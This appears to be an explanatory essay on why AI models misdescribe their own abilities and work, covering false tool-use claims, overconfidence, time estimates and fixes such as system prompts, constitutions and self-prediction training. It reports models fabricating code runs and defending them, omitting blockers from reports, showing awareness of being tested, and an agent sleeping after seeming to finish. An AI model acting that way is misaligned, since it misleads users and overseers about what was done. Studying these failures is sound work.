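A user playing a chess-like game asked the chatbot to choose moves by calling a random function. The chatbot reported that the function had returned 3. Several turns later, the user asked whether the chatbot had really called the function, and it conceded that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusals were most common for images because a text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture, though in one case it supplied a link to a screenshot that did not exist. An invented summary of a web page looks like a real one, so the user may never find out. Of 144 users who assumed that the chatbot could open web pages, 26 (18%) did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 users who asked for an image or another file did so in more than one conversation. This fits the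 idea that people learn from a visible failure, but the researchers point out that users who were refused an image may have gone elsewhere.

GPT-4 refused in 27.2% of its conversations and the weaker GPT-3.5 in 36.0%, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for multiple conversations from the same user.

### The code that o3 said it had run

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, belonged to a later generation of models that reason privately before they answer. The research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version without tools and found that it "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends these fabrications when users question them.

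In one exchange, o3 gave a large number and said it had used a program to check that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a mistake in copying it from the program's window. In another exchange, o3 said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

A model's false claim to have run code may come from an outdated self-model. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, including one that runs Python, so "I ran the code" would often have been true during training. A model that learned to describe its work this way and then lost the tool would overclaim, as expected from an outdated self-model. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although the reasoning models also differed in other ways.

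An outdated self-model can't explain o3's claim that it ran code on a laptop, because no version of o3 ever owned one. Programmers often mention their computer when they write about their work, and o3 presumably learned from them how to describe running code.

Transluce also pointed out that the private reasoning behind an answer is removed before the user's next message, so a model asked how it reached the answer may no longer have the information. The honest reply would then be that it doesn't know. Some of the stroke patients in the Bronx also seem to have answered without the information they needed when they claimed to have grabbed the examiner's hand but could say little about how.

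### A prompt that lists a missing tool

A model can also overclaim because the deployer has told it something false. A report about Kagi's assistant describes a system prompt that still included a search tool when search was switched off. A model that offered to search because of that prompt would be reading its instructions correctly. The description was presumably accurate while search was on, so it was outdated in the strict sense, but the outdated information was in the prompt rather than the model's weights.

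This is the reverse of the mistake in which a deployer connects a browser but leaves in a line saying that the model has none. It is probably more harmful, because a user who gets a denial at least knows to look elsewhere. The harm depends on whether the model tries to call the missing tool. If it does, it should get an error and can report it. The Cursor agent that had lost its search function reported the loss when the user asked. If the model answers without trying the tool, nothing in the session shows that the prompt is wrong.

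### Leaving out what went wrong

Current models usually do have tools, and the false impressions they give are often about how well the work went. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement of the two models it released in November 2026, reported that in two tests both failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra had. The safety report released with them, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page titled "Blocker Deception".

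An outdated self-model is a poor explanation here. The model found during the session that the file was missing, so the evidence was recent and available, but it left this out when it wrote its report. OpenAI also found that additional instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models had the information but did not routinely report it.

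In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. He is not reassured, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and he expects test results to become more misleading over time. If he is right, the omissions could be more common in ordinary use than in the tests.

However, GPT-6 Astra was a fairly demanding model to compare against. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. GPT-6.2 could be worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles and still be better than older models, though the flags covered many other kinds of misbehaviour.

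### Can models predict what they will manage?

An assistant that can predict it will probably fail can warn the user before starting. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether versions of Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can make such predictions.

In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still tended to give higher estimates for the tasks they solved, so their estimates distinguished easier tasks from harder ones to some extent.

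Newer and larger models were generally no better at recognising which tasks they could solve. But the Claude models seemed to be improving at this, and their overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable model. Most of them were still worse at recognising which tasks they could solve than several Llama and GPT models.

The second experiment attached money to the estimates. The researchers offered each model nine contracts, one after another, and each contract was for one programming task. The model could decline. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. When the chance of success is *p*, the expected profit in dollars is

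*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1

A model that puts its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 60 cents and should accept. But Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve only half, which means accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would accept only those and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

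The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the models could learn from them. The researchers ran 512 of these nine-contract sequences. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and kept earning roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most.

Sonnet 3.5's estimates came down somewhat, and because it was reluctant to take risks, it turned down many more contracts. It did not get better at picking out the tasks it could solve. The other models' choices also made sense given their estimates, but they earned less than they could have because those estimates were too high.

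None of the models lowered its average estimate to 50%, although they failed half of the tasks they attempted. Nine contracts are too few to bring a moderately confident model down that far. Suppose that a model starts out expecting to solve 80% of the tasks, and is as sure of this as if it had already solved four out of five. If it then accepts eight contracts and fails four, it has eight successes in 13 tasks, counting the first five, so its estimate should be 62%. Nine contracts should still lower the estimate a good deal, but GPT-4.1's hardly changed. In the belief-updating formula, this means that it gave its failures almost no weight.

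The third experiment gave models 499 longer software problems and allowed up to 70 tool calls on each. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the problem. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on problems they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The models with private reasoning did no better than those without it.

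Barkan and colleagues switched off private reasoning in the first two experiments, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before "predicting" the result. So those experiments may not show how reasoning models behave in normal use. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were about a year behind the best models of late 2026.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that agents can also remain overconfident after finishing a task. In the worst case, Gemini estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded when its true success rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs when reviewing the work tended to produce the most accurate estimates, though they were still too high.

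### How people compare

People, like chatbots, can overestimate how well they will do on an unfamiliar task. In *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (2025), Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand.

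Afterwards, people who had done badly lowered their estimates, while the chatbots often did not. Gemini, the most extreme case, predicted that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had identified about 14. Even the patients with AHP in London mostly rated a failed attempt well below their prediction.

Gemini's striking result shouldn't be generalised to all chatbots. Barkan and colleagues summarise the Carnegie Mellon study as finding that the models' estimates were usually about as accurate as people's, or better. The models' weakness seems to be mainly in learning from how they have just performed. A person who can't identify a sketch will remember being stumped. A chatbot that produces a fluent answer to every sketch may have no comparable signal, or may have one and not use it.

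The comparison with Barkan and colleagues' contracts is also inexact because they told the models whether each attempt had succeeded, and some models then became more cautious. A chatbot that has to judge its own sketches has a harder task.

### What causes the false claims

Many false claims take their form from text written by people. Programming tutorials usually show code followed by its output, so a model that has written a program will tend to write an output next, whether or not the program has run. Human-written text is also the best explanation for claims that no AI system could ever have made truthfully, such as the one about the MacBook.

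Other false claims could come from training text that describes better-equipped systems. GPT-3.5's training text included years of writing about voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, which could set reminders, so a model playing the part of an assistant might well confirm that it had set one. The same cause could explain why the Gemini model that had a tool for telling the time mentioned having searched Google. Such errors should also be getting more common, because most recent text about chatbots describes products that can search and run code, while some people use today's models without those tools. This is only a prediction, since none of these studies compared models trained on text from different years.

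Post-training may also reward confident claims of completion, because it favours answers that get high ratings. O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that training on human ratings can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. A rater who cannot see whether the code ran may prefer "I tested this and it works" to "I couldn't test this". This is probably the best explanation of why GPT-6.2 omitted obstacles even though it had the relevant facts. It would also help explain why asking an agent to look for bugs improves its estimates, because finding a fault then counts as doing the job well.

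The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect, however. OpenAI's reasoning models invent code runs more often, which fits this cause but fits the loss of a Python tool equally well. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident, so post-training doesn't inevitably make the problem worse.

An experiment could test whether some of these false claims are left over from tools a model used to have. Researchers could take a model before and after it learned to use a Python tool and give both versions requests that need code to run, with no tool available. If the later version claimed much more often to have run code, part of the habit would come from the tool it used to have. The researchers could also ask both versions to do something neither could ever do, such as weigh a parcel. A rise in false claims there would point to a general habit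 of claiming success.

Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to think staleness explains only a small part of overclaiming. It can't explain the web pages that ChatGPT claimed to have read in 2023, because no earlier ChatGPT could read them. It may well explain some of the code runs that o3 claimed, and it does explain why a model claims to have a disabled tool that its deployer left in the prompt.

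Old text about AI should lead a model to underestimate itself, but the models that Barkan and colleagues tested expected to succeed at tasks they failed. If old text does affect their estimates, it presumably lowers them, and other causes must be raising them by more.

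## Human timescales in models' estimates of their own work

In one test, GPT-5 estimated that it would need about six minutes to build a web page, then finished in 53 seconds. The overestimate probably comes from training data, which includes many tutorials and project plans that mention how long tasks take people, but very little about how long they take models.

Models can estimate fairly well how long tasks take people. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long people would need for a set of software tasks, compared its answers with people's own estimates and with tracked times, and found its accuracy promising.

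A model's own running time is harder to learn because it doesn't depend on the model's weights alone. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of a model writing 200 tokens (words or word fragments) of code. This might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 on a home graphics card, or 8 through an online service with network delays. As with web search, no answer fixed in training can be right in every deployment.

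### Short tasks

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, ranging from a trivial program to a long essay, asked each model how many seconds it would need, and then timed it.

| Model | Median estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation between estimate and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The study's main finding, that models overestimate how long their work takes by a factor of 4 to 7, holds only for the two OpenAI models. The two small open models typically underestimated, and their estimates had no reliable relation to the actual times.

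Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that sounded harder was quicker. GPT-5 got 2 of these 11 right (18%), which suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty. The result is uncertain, though, because some of the differences were tiny, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4, and the other three models scored close to chance. Even if all four had been guessing, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least one scored this low.

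A task's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared experts' ratings of 500 programming tasks with the number of tokens that eight models used on them. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a person more than an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

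Garikaparthi then tested the models on six tasks that required tools, such as debugging a project. GPT-5 overestimated its time on five of them by 5 to 10 times and on the sixth by 26 times. GPT-4o was less consistent. It completed only a third of the tasks. It ran for about ten minutes on four of the six and underestimated its time on three of those four.

### Longer tasks in Claude Code and Codex

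Most of those tasks took seconds. In August 2026, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reported tests on work lasting minutes or hours. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 (in Claude Code) and GPT-5.5 (in Codex) estimated how long they would take to rebuild existing programs from scratch, then rebuilt them. Opus 4.8 estimated 99 minutes on average and took 85. GPT-5.5 estimated 72 minutes and took 17.5. Both models guessed roughly an hour and a half for most programs, and Opus 4.8 looks much better calibrated because it happened to run for about that long.

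On a wider set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated how long the work would take by a factor of about 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 7. Each model gave similar estimates in Claude Code and Codex, although GPT models took about 2.5 times as many steps in Claude Code. So the estimates did not seem to reflect how the model would work in each program.

In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) published a larger version of these tests in *AgentTime*. They asked three agents to predict how long they would take on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including exam questions, programming and desktop work. In separate sessions, the agents did the tasks with no time limit.

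| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3× |

Models from two companies had the same median forecast, although their running times differed by a factor of two. This suggests that the forecasts share a source, and text about human work is a good candidate.

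The newest models overestimate their running times much less than GPT-5 did, but this doesn't show that their self-models are more accurate. All three agents used their maximum reasoning effort, which makes them slower. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times because its running time moved closer to a human's. Individual forecasts were also still off, in either direction, by a typical factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and 2.9 for Astra.

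Claude Code may discourage estimates, since the blog post *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces instructions to plan "without time estimates". These instructions might make Claude's forecasts there less natural, although the similar estimates in Codex suggest that the effect is small.

### Converting an estimate, and why the conversion expires

The simplest remedy is to divide each estimate by a correction factor. GPT-5 estimated 360 seconds for the web page and took 53, so the factor is 360 / 53, or about 6.8. The table shows the results of applying this factor to Garikaparthi's other five tool-using tasks, with the estimates calculated from the published times and ratios.

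| Task | GPT-5's estimate | Estimate ÷ 6.8 | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug a project | 418 s | 61 s | 44 s |
| Analyse data | 242 s | 36 s | 41 s |
| Build a command-line tool | 600 s | 88 s | 75 s |
| Tidy up old code | 476 s | 70 s | 67 s |
| Write a set of tests | 1,482 s | 218 s | 57 s |

The factor works acceptably for four of the five tasks and badly for the last, but it holds only for this model at this speed. If the company moved GPT-5 to hardware that produces tokens twice as fast, the web page would take about 26 seconds, assuming nearly all the time is spent producing tokens. The model's estimate would still be six minutes, because its weights would be the same and the prompt wouldn't mention the new speed. The correct factor would then be about 13.6, and dividing by 6.8 would give twice the actual time.

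A correction factor also stops working when tasks get longer. A model that always guesses 90 minutes overestimates a ten-minute job ninefold and underestimates a three-hour job by half. Dividing by 9 corrects the first estimate but reduces the second to ten minutes. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling every few months, so a factor measured on last year's tasks is soon applied to much longer ones. This matters less for the agents in the October study, whose forecasts rose nearly in proportion to their running times.

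There is also no single rate for converting human time into time with AI. METR (2026) had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates imply time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. The figures include the time people spent supervising, so they don't measure the model's own speed, but such a wide range within one organisation is evidence against a universal conversion factor.

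It is unclear how much telling a model about its error helps. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 that it had overestimated the time for one task by a factor of 4.2, then gave it five new tasks. Its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3, but the tasks before and after were different, and its estimates for individual tasks were still off by a factor of 2 to 4.

### What timestamps change

Timestamps help a model say how long a task took, which is different from predicting how long it will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked their three agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken, while gradually removing information. The agents were almost exactly right when they had a tool that reported the elapsed time. They were still fairly accurate without it, because their sessions contained many clues, such as file dates and test reports ending in "Finished in 2.34s".

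When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two models' errors reached about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those questions, all three were wrong by a factor of 2 or less, so the transcript still gave them some idea of the time.

A model that has a clock may still check it too late. When the researchers asked Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock so that it could "pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and answered after 15 minutes. Astra usually kept to a requested duration, typically missing by a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts of its own running time were much less accurate. It also didn't always work for the whole time, even when it finished on schedule. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could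 classify, it deliberately slept after appearing to finish.

Elapsed time also matters between messages, because information goes out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models would fetch fresh information after a delay, and found that they often failed to allow for the time that had passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that such failures continue when models receive timestamps. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that explicit reminders of the time did change the results of negotiations with a deadline, which suggests the models had not been keeping track by themselves.

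### Other explanations for the long estimates

Garikaparthi emphasises that models have no sense of elapsed time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) notes that a model could in theory calculate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced, but only if it had information about its own speed. This probably explains why the error persists, but not why the estimates are too long, since a model with no information could just as easily guess too low, as the two small open models did. A clock also wouldn't help much before a task begins.

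There is good evidence that models don't generally pad their estimates by giving higher figures than they expect to need. If they did, they should also overestimate how many tokens they will use, but Bai and colleagues found the opposite in all eight models. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models in four environments how much more of a budget they would need to finish a task, and underestimates were more common than overestimates in all 20 combinations. Models might still pad their time estimates, because people do that when they make promises.

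The token results also fit the idea that models base their time estimates on how long people take. Human workers don't count tokens, so there is no comparable human figure for token use. A model might instead base its token estimates on what it has read about chatbots. Those estimates would be much too low for programming agents, which Bai and colleagues found use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat about code. That would be a stale self-model in the strict sense, but this is only a guess, since nobody has tested where the token estimates come from.

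The third rival explanation is that models guess a middling time for every task and so overestimate short ones. This fits the estimates Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave when rebuilding programs. But in the October study, Sol's forecasts rose almost in proportion to its running times and were still about three times too long, so middling guesses can't be the whole explanation.

### Borrowed from people or from older AI systems?

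Text about human work is the most likely source of the long estimates, but the models don't just repeat human times. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long various tasks would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For one large program, Fable 5 estimated 240,000 minutes for a person and 480 for itself. On short tasks, neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person. The worst overestimates in the August tests were also on short tasks, as we would expect if models start from a human time and don't reduce it enough.

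A model's estimate of how long its work will take would reflect an outdated self-model if it were based on older, slower AI agents, but not if it were based on people. For most programming tasks, both sources would make the estimate too long, so it isn't yet possible to tell from the results which one models use.

Desktop tasks, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet, could help show whether a model bases its time estimates on people or on older AI agents. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reported that agents took tens of minutes over tasks that people finish in a few. A model that borrows from people should therefore give a short estimate, and one that describes the agents of 2025 should give a long one. *cua-speedrun* (2026) has since timed 56 configurations of newer agents on 50 such tasks, with a human reference time of about 112 seconds. Researchers could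 ask current agents to forecast their times on the tasks that these agents finish about as fast as people do. Forecasts of 20 or 30 minutes would point to an outdated picture of AI.

There is already a hint of this in the preliminary study, where desktop tasks were the main exception because both models expected a human expert to do better than an AI agent on them. That expectation may have been correct for the agents they were describing, so someone would need to compare each forecast with the model's actual running time.

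A cleaner experiment would use an invented task. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which the task takes people an hour and earlier AI systems five minutes, train another copy on documents with the two times swapped, and ask each copy how long it would take. If the first copy said about an hour and the second about five minutes, they would be basing their estimates on human times. The reverse would mean that they were using the times of earlier AI systems. I expect a mixture, with human times dominating for programming, where there is far more text about people, and the times of earlier AI systems mattering more for desktop work.

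## How a self-model can be kept current

Timestamps help a model report how long a task took, but a model that wrongly reports having no search tool needs a different correction. Developers can tell a model what it is and can do, train it to predict its own behaviour, or have it try things and record the results. These methods correct different errors, and the corrections can become outdated.

### Descriptions in the prompt

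The quickest method is to write current facts into the system prompt. In its chat apps, Anthropic uses the prompt to give Claude the date at the start of every conversation and to describe the company's current models and products. Updates to this prompt don't apply to the API, so developers who build on Claude have to supply this information themselves.

Willison describes a prompt that made up for an old training cutoff. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without this line, the model would deny this, partly because it had learned in training that he had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026.

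A prompt can also include a warning that it may be out of date. In one prompt, Anthropic told Claude about events after its training cutoff, involving a suspension and export controls, and added that Claude knew about them "only from this notice". It also told Claude to look for newer information when it could search. Anthropic noted that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that name a different model may be correct.

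Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, describes Fable 5.1 as the newest model in the Claude 5 family. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Unless Anthropic has edited the line, people who still use Fable 5.1 may get a wrong answer when they ask for the newest model. The statement that the model is Fable 5.1 will stay true whatever Anthropic releases next. The claim about the newest model would also have stayed true if it had included "as of 1 September 2026".

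### Descriptions generated from the current settings

People forget to edit prompts, as seems to have happened when Kagi's prompt listed a search tool that was switched off. Software can avoid this by generating the description from the session's settings. Claude's apps may already work this way. When Willison asked Claude about instructions missing from Anthropic's published prompt, Claude replied that sections on memory, web search and file creation "get added depending on what's enabled for the session". This is Claude's own account, but it is detailed and fits the way the product works.

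The memory feature shows why a model's description of itself has to come from the settings. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, in August 2026 memory was on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. Someone with both a personal and a work account could ask the same model whether it remembers past chats, and the correct answer could differ between the two.

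A description generated from the settings is accurate only at the time the software writes it. If a user switches off search halfway through a conversation, the software has to write a new one. The settings show which tools a deployer has connected but not whether they work, so the description may still list a search service that is down. An accurate list can also mislead a model that treats it as a complete account of its abilities, although adding a few sentences about scope greatly reduced that error.

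### Descriptions in the training data

A few lines in a prompt are a small part of what a model has read about AI, most of which may describe earlier systems. Developers can also put a description of the model into its training data, as Anthropic does with the constitution it published in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write training material for later versions, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

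Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Claude in *Claude's Constitution* that it is "distinct from all prior conceptions of AI" it learned about in training, and that it need not see itself through them. They reject the robots of science fiction, a digital human and a "simple AI chat assistant" as descriptions of Claude. They also acknowledge that the training data is unlikely to fully reflect what each new model is.

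This should weaken some outdated descriptions, but it doesn't provide new ones. A model that has learned not to describe itself as a 2023 chatbot still needs information about whether it can search the web. The constitution makes few statements about specific abilities, which is probably wise. For example, it says that Claude "can lack persistent memory". If Askell and colleagues had written that Claude lacks it, the sentence would have misled many customers by August.

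No one has published a measurement of whether the constitution makes Claude less likely to deny having tools that it has. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers don't always match the constitution, so the document's good wording is weak evidence that Claude's self-model is accurate.

The constitution will also go out of date. Askell and colleagues expect to revise it and think parts of it may come to look "misguided". Anthropic promises to keep a current version on its website, but updating the website doesn't change a model already trained on the old version. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document and discussions of it will spread through later training data, with no clean way to remove them. A future Claude could then learn from both a revised constitution and years of commentary on this one.

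Synthetic persona pretraining (August 2026) supplies the description even earlier. Minder and colleagues added first-person comments to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. Another model wrote them, using a constitution that set out the desired values. The researchers then post-trained the model on conversations in the same voice, so that the assistant would take on the character from the comments.

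The models had up to 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Models that saw the comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution better than models that saw them only near the end. They also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas. This advantage grew from about 4 points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones. Seeing the comments only near the end was enough to make models resist attempts to talk them into harmful answers.

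Minder and colleagues tested values, resistance to manipulation and general ability, but not whether models describe their tools correctly. Researchers could try the method on that problem by adding a comment to old forum posts about chatbots that can't browse, explaining that an assistant's tools vary and that it should check the current list. The comment should not claim that the assistant can browse, because pretraining is the earliest stage of development, so a specific claim made there has the longest time to become false before release and is hard for the developer to remove. The method's benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character, so sample conversations in which the assistant denies having tools might cancel the comment's effect.

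| Method | Lag it can close | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution or comments in the training data | Text about earlier systems | When the facts change before the next training run |
| Handwritten system prompt | Changes between training and use | When somebody forgets to edit it |
| Description generated from the settings | Tools added or removed since training | When the settings change after the software has written it |

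### Training a model to predict itself

A developer can write down that a model has a search tool, but can't easily describe how the model will behave in every situation. The model might be able to work that out. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked, and there is older evidence that training can improve such predictions.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt, such as an unfinished list of animals, and asked for one property of the answer they would give, such as its second letter. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then ran the same prompt in a separate session to see what each model answered.

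Before being trained on examples of their own behaviour, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 such examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompt not included in that training.

This could mean only that GPT-4o had learned patterns from the examples, which any good model could do. So the researchers trained a second model on the record of the first one's behaviour and compared their predictions:

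| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was generally the stronger model, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so giving it more did not close the gap. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

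Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. The new training contained no examples of self-prediction, so a model that relied on a stored list of its habits should have gone on predicting its old behaviour. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

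Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer, then reading off the second letter. If they are right, much of this self-knowledge can't become outdated, because the same weights produce the answer and the prediction, so any training that changes one also changes the other. But the predictions were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and some matched the old behaviour, perhaps by luck.

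The ability was also narrow. Models could not beat the guessing baseline when asked about longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write or how long a reply would be. Simulation would explain this, since a model can't work through a whole story before giving a one-word answer. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change their own answer when a user asked if they were sure. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve scores on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their situation.

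A model also can't discover a new tool through simulation. If a deployer connects a search engine, the weights stay the same, so the model has to learn about the tool from its prompt. The same applies to faster hardware. Self-prediction training can therefore help a model keep up with changes in its weights, but not with changes in its tools or hardware.

Later studies found weaker signs of self-knowledge in models without this special training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models about grammar and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

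Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided asking models about themselves, because models learn from human writing to give plausible self-reports, and borrowed a method from research on animals instead. Models played a game in which they could answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results they had seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

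He measured how closely these choices followed the model's earlier results on the same questions, after removing the influence of obvious clues such as question length. The measure is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. The highest value among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Newer models generally did better.

These scores may underestimate the models' knowledge. Some models were very reluctant to pass questions to a teammate, even one with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering. When models kept a question, their answer differed from the one they gave in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time. So a model's confidence in one setting may not reliably predict what it does in another, even with the same weights.

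### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to teach models which tasks they can do. The model first writes tasks that it thinks it can or can't do. It then judges each task eight times as feasible or infeasible, and earns a reward of

(number of judgements that agree with the majority) / 8

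If six of the eight judgements agree, the reward is 0.75. If all eight agree, it is 1.

After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.6% to 43.0% on a test of whether it judged its own tasks consistently, and Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 39.2% to 48.3%. The paper's headline gain of 28% is relative to Llama's starting score, which rose by 9.4 percentage points. Both models also improved by about six or seven points at telling answerable from unanswerable questions on an outside benchmark.

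The main problem is that the reward measures whether the eight judgements agree, not whether they are true. A model that has search earns the full reward if all eight judgements deny it, but only half if it is unsure and they split evenly, although its uncertainty is closer to the truth. This training could make an outdated self-model harder to correct.

It would also miss many of the relevant abilities. During training, the models learned to write tasks on which they could easily agree with themselves, so Kale and Dhami filtered out tasks containing words such as "image" and "video". This was a sensible fix, but it removed tasks that a model can or can't do depending on its tools.

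One of Qwen's "infeasible" tasks was to find a way to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model of this size could probably write code for that, so Qwen seems to have confused what it can't do with what it shouldn't do. Making its judgements consistent would not correct that mistake either.

The paper lists a temperature of 0 for the judgements, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output. Eight judgements of the same task should then be almost identical, so nearly every task should earn the full reward. Either the setting is an error or the reward contributed less to the results than the paper suggests.

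A better reward would compare the model's judgement with the result of an attempt. Kale and Dhami did something like this for the 50 feasible examples they used to start the process. The model tried each task three times, and graduate students checked the solutions. Doing this throughout training would take more work, but it would reward models for judging their abilities correctly.

### Robots that work out their own shape

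Some robots revise their self-models by trying out actions. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It had motors in its joints and sensors that measured how far its body tilted.

The robot made a random movement and recorded the tilt. Its software then generated several models of a body that could have produced this result and searched for a movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot tried that movement next. If one model predicts that moving a certain leg will tip the body to the left and another predicts that it will tip to the right, one attempt can rule out at least one of them.

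After 16 movements, the software used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, revised its model and found a different gait without an engineer telling it which part was missing.

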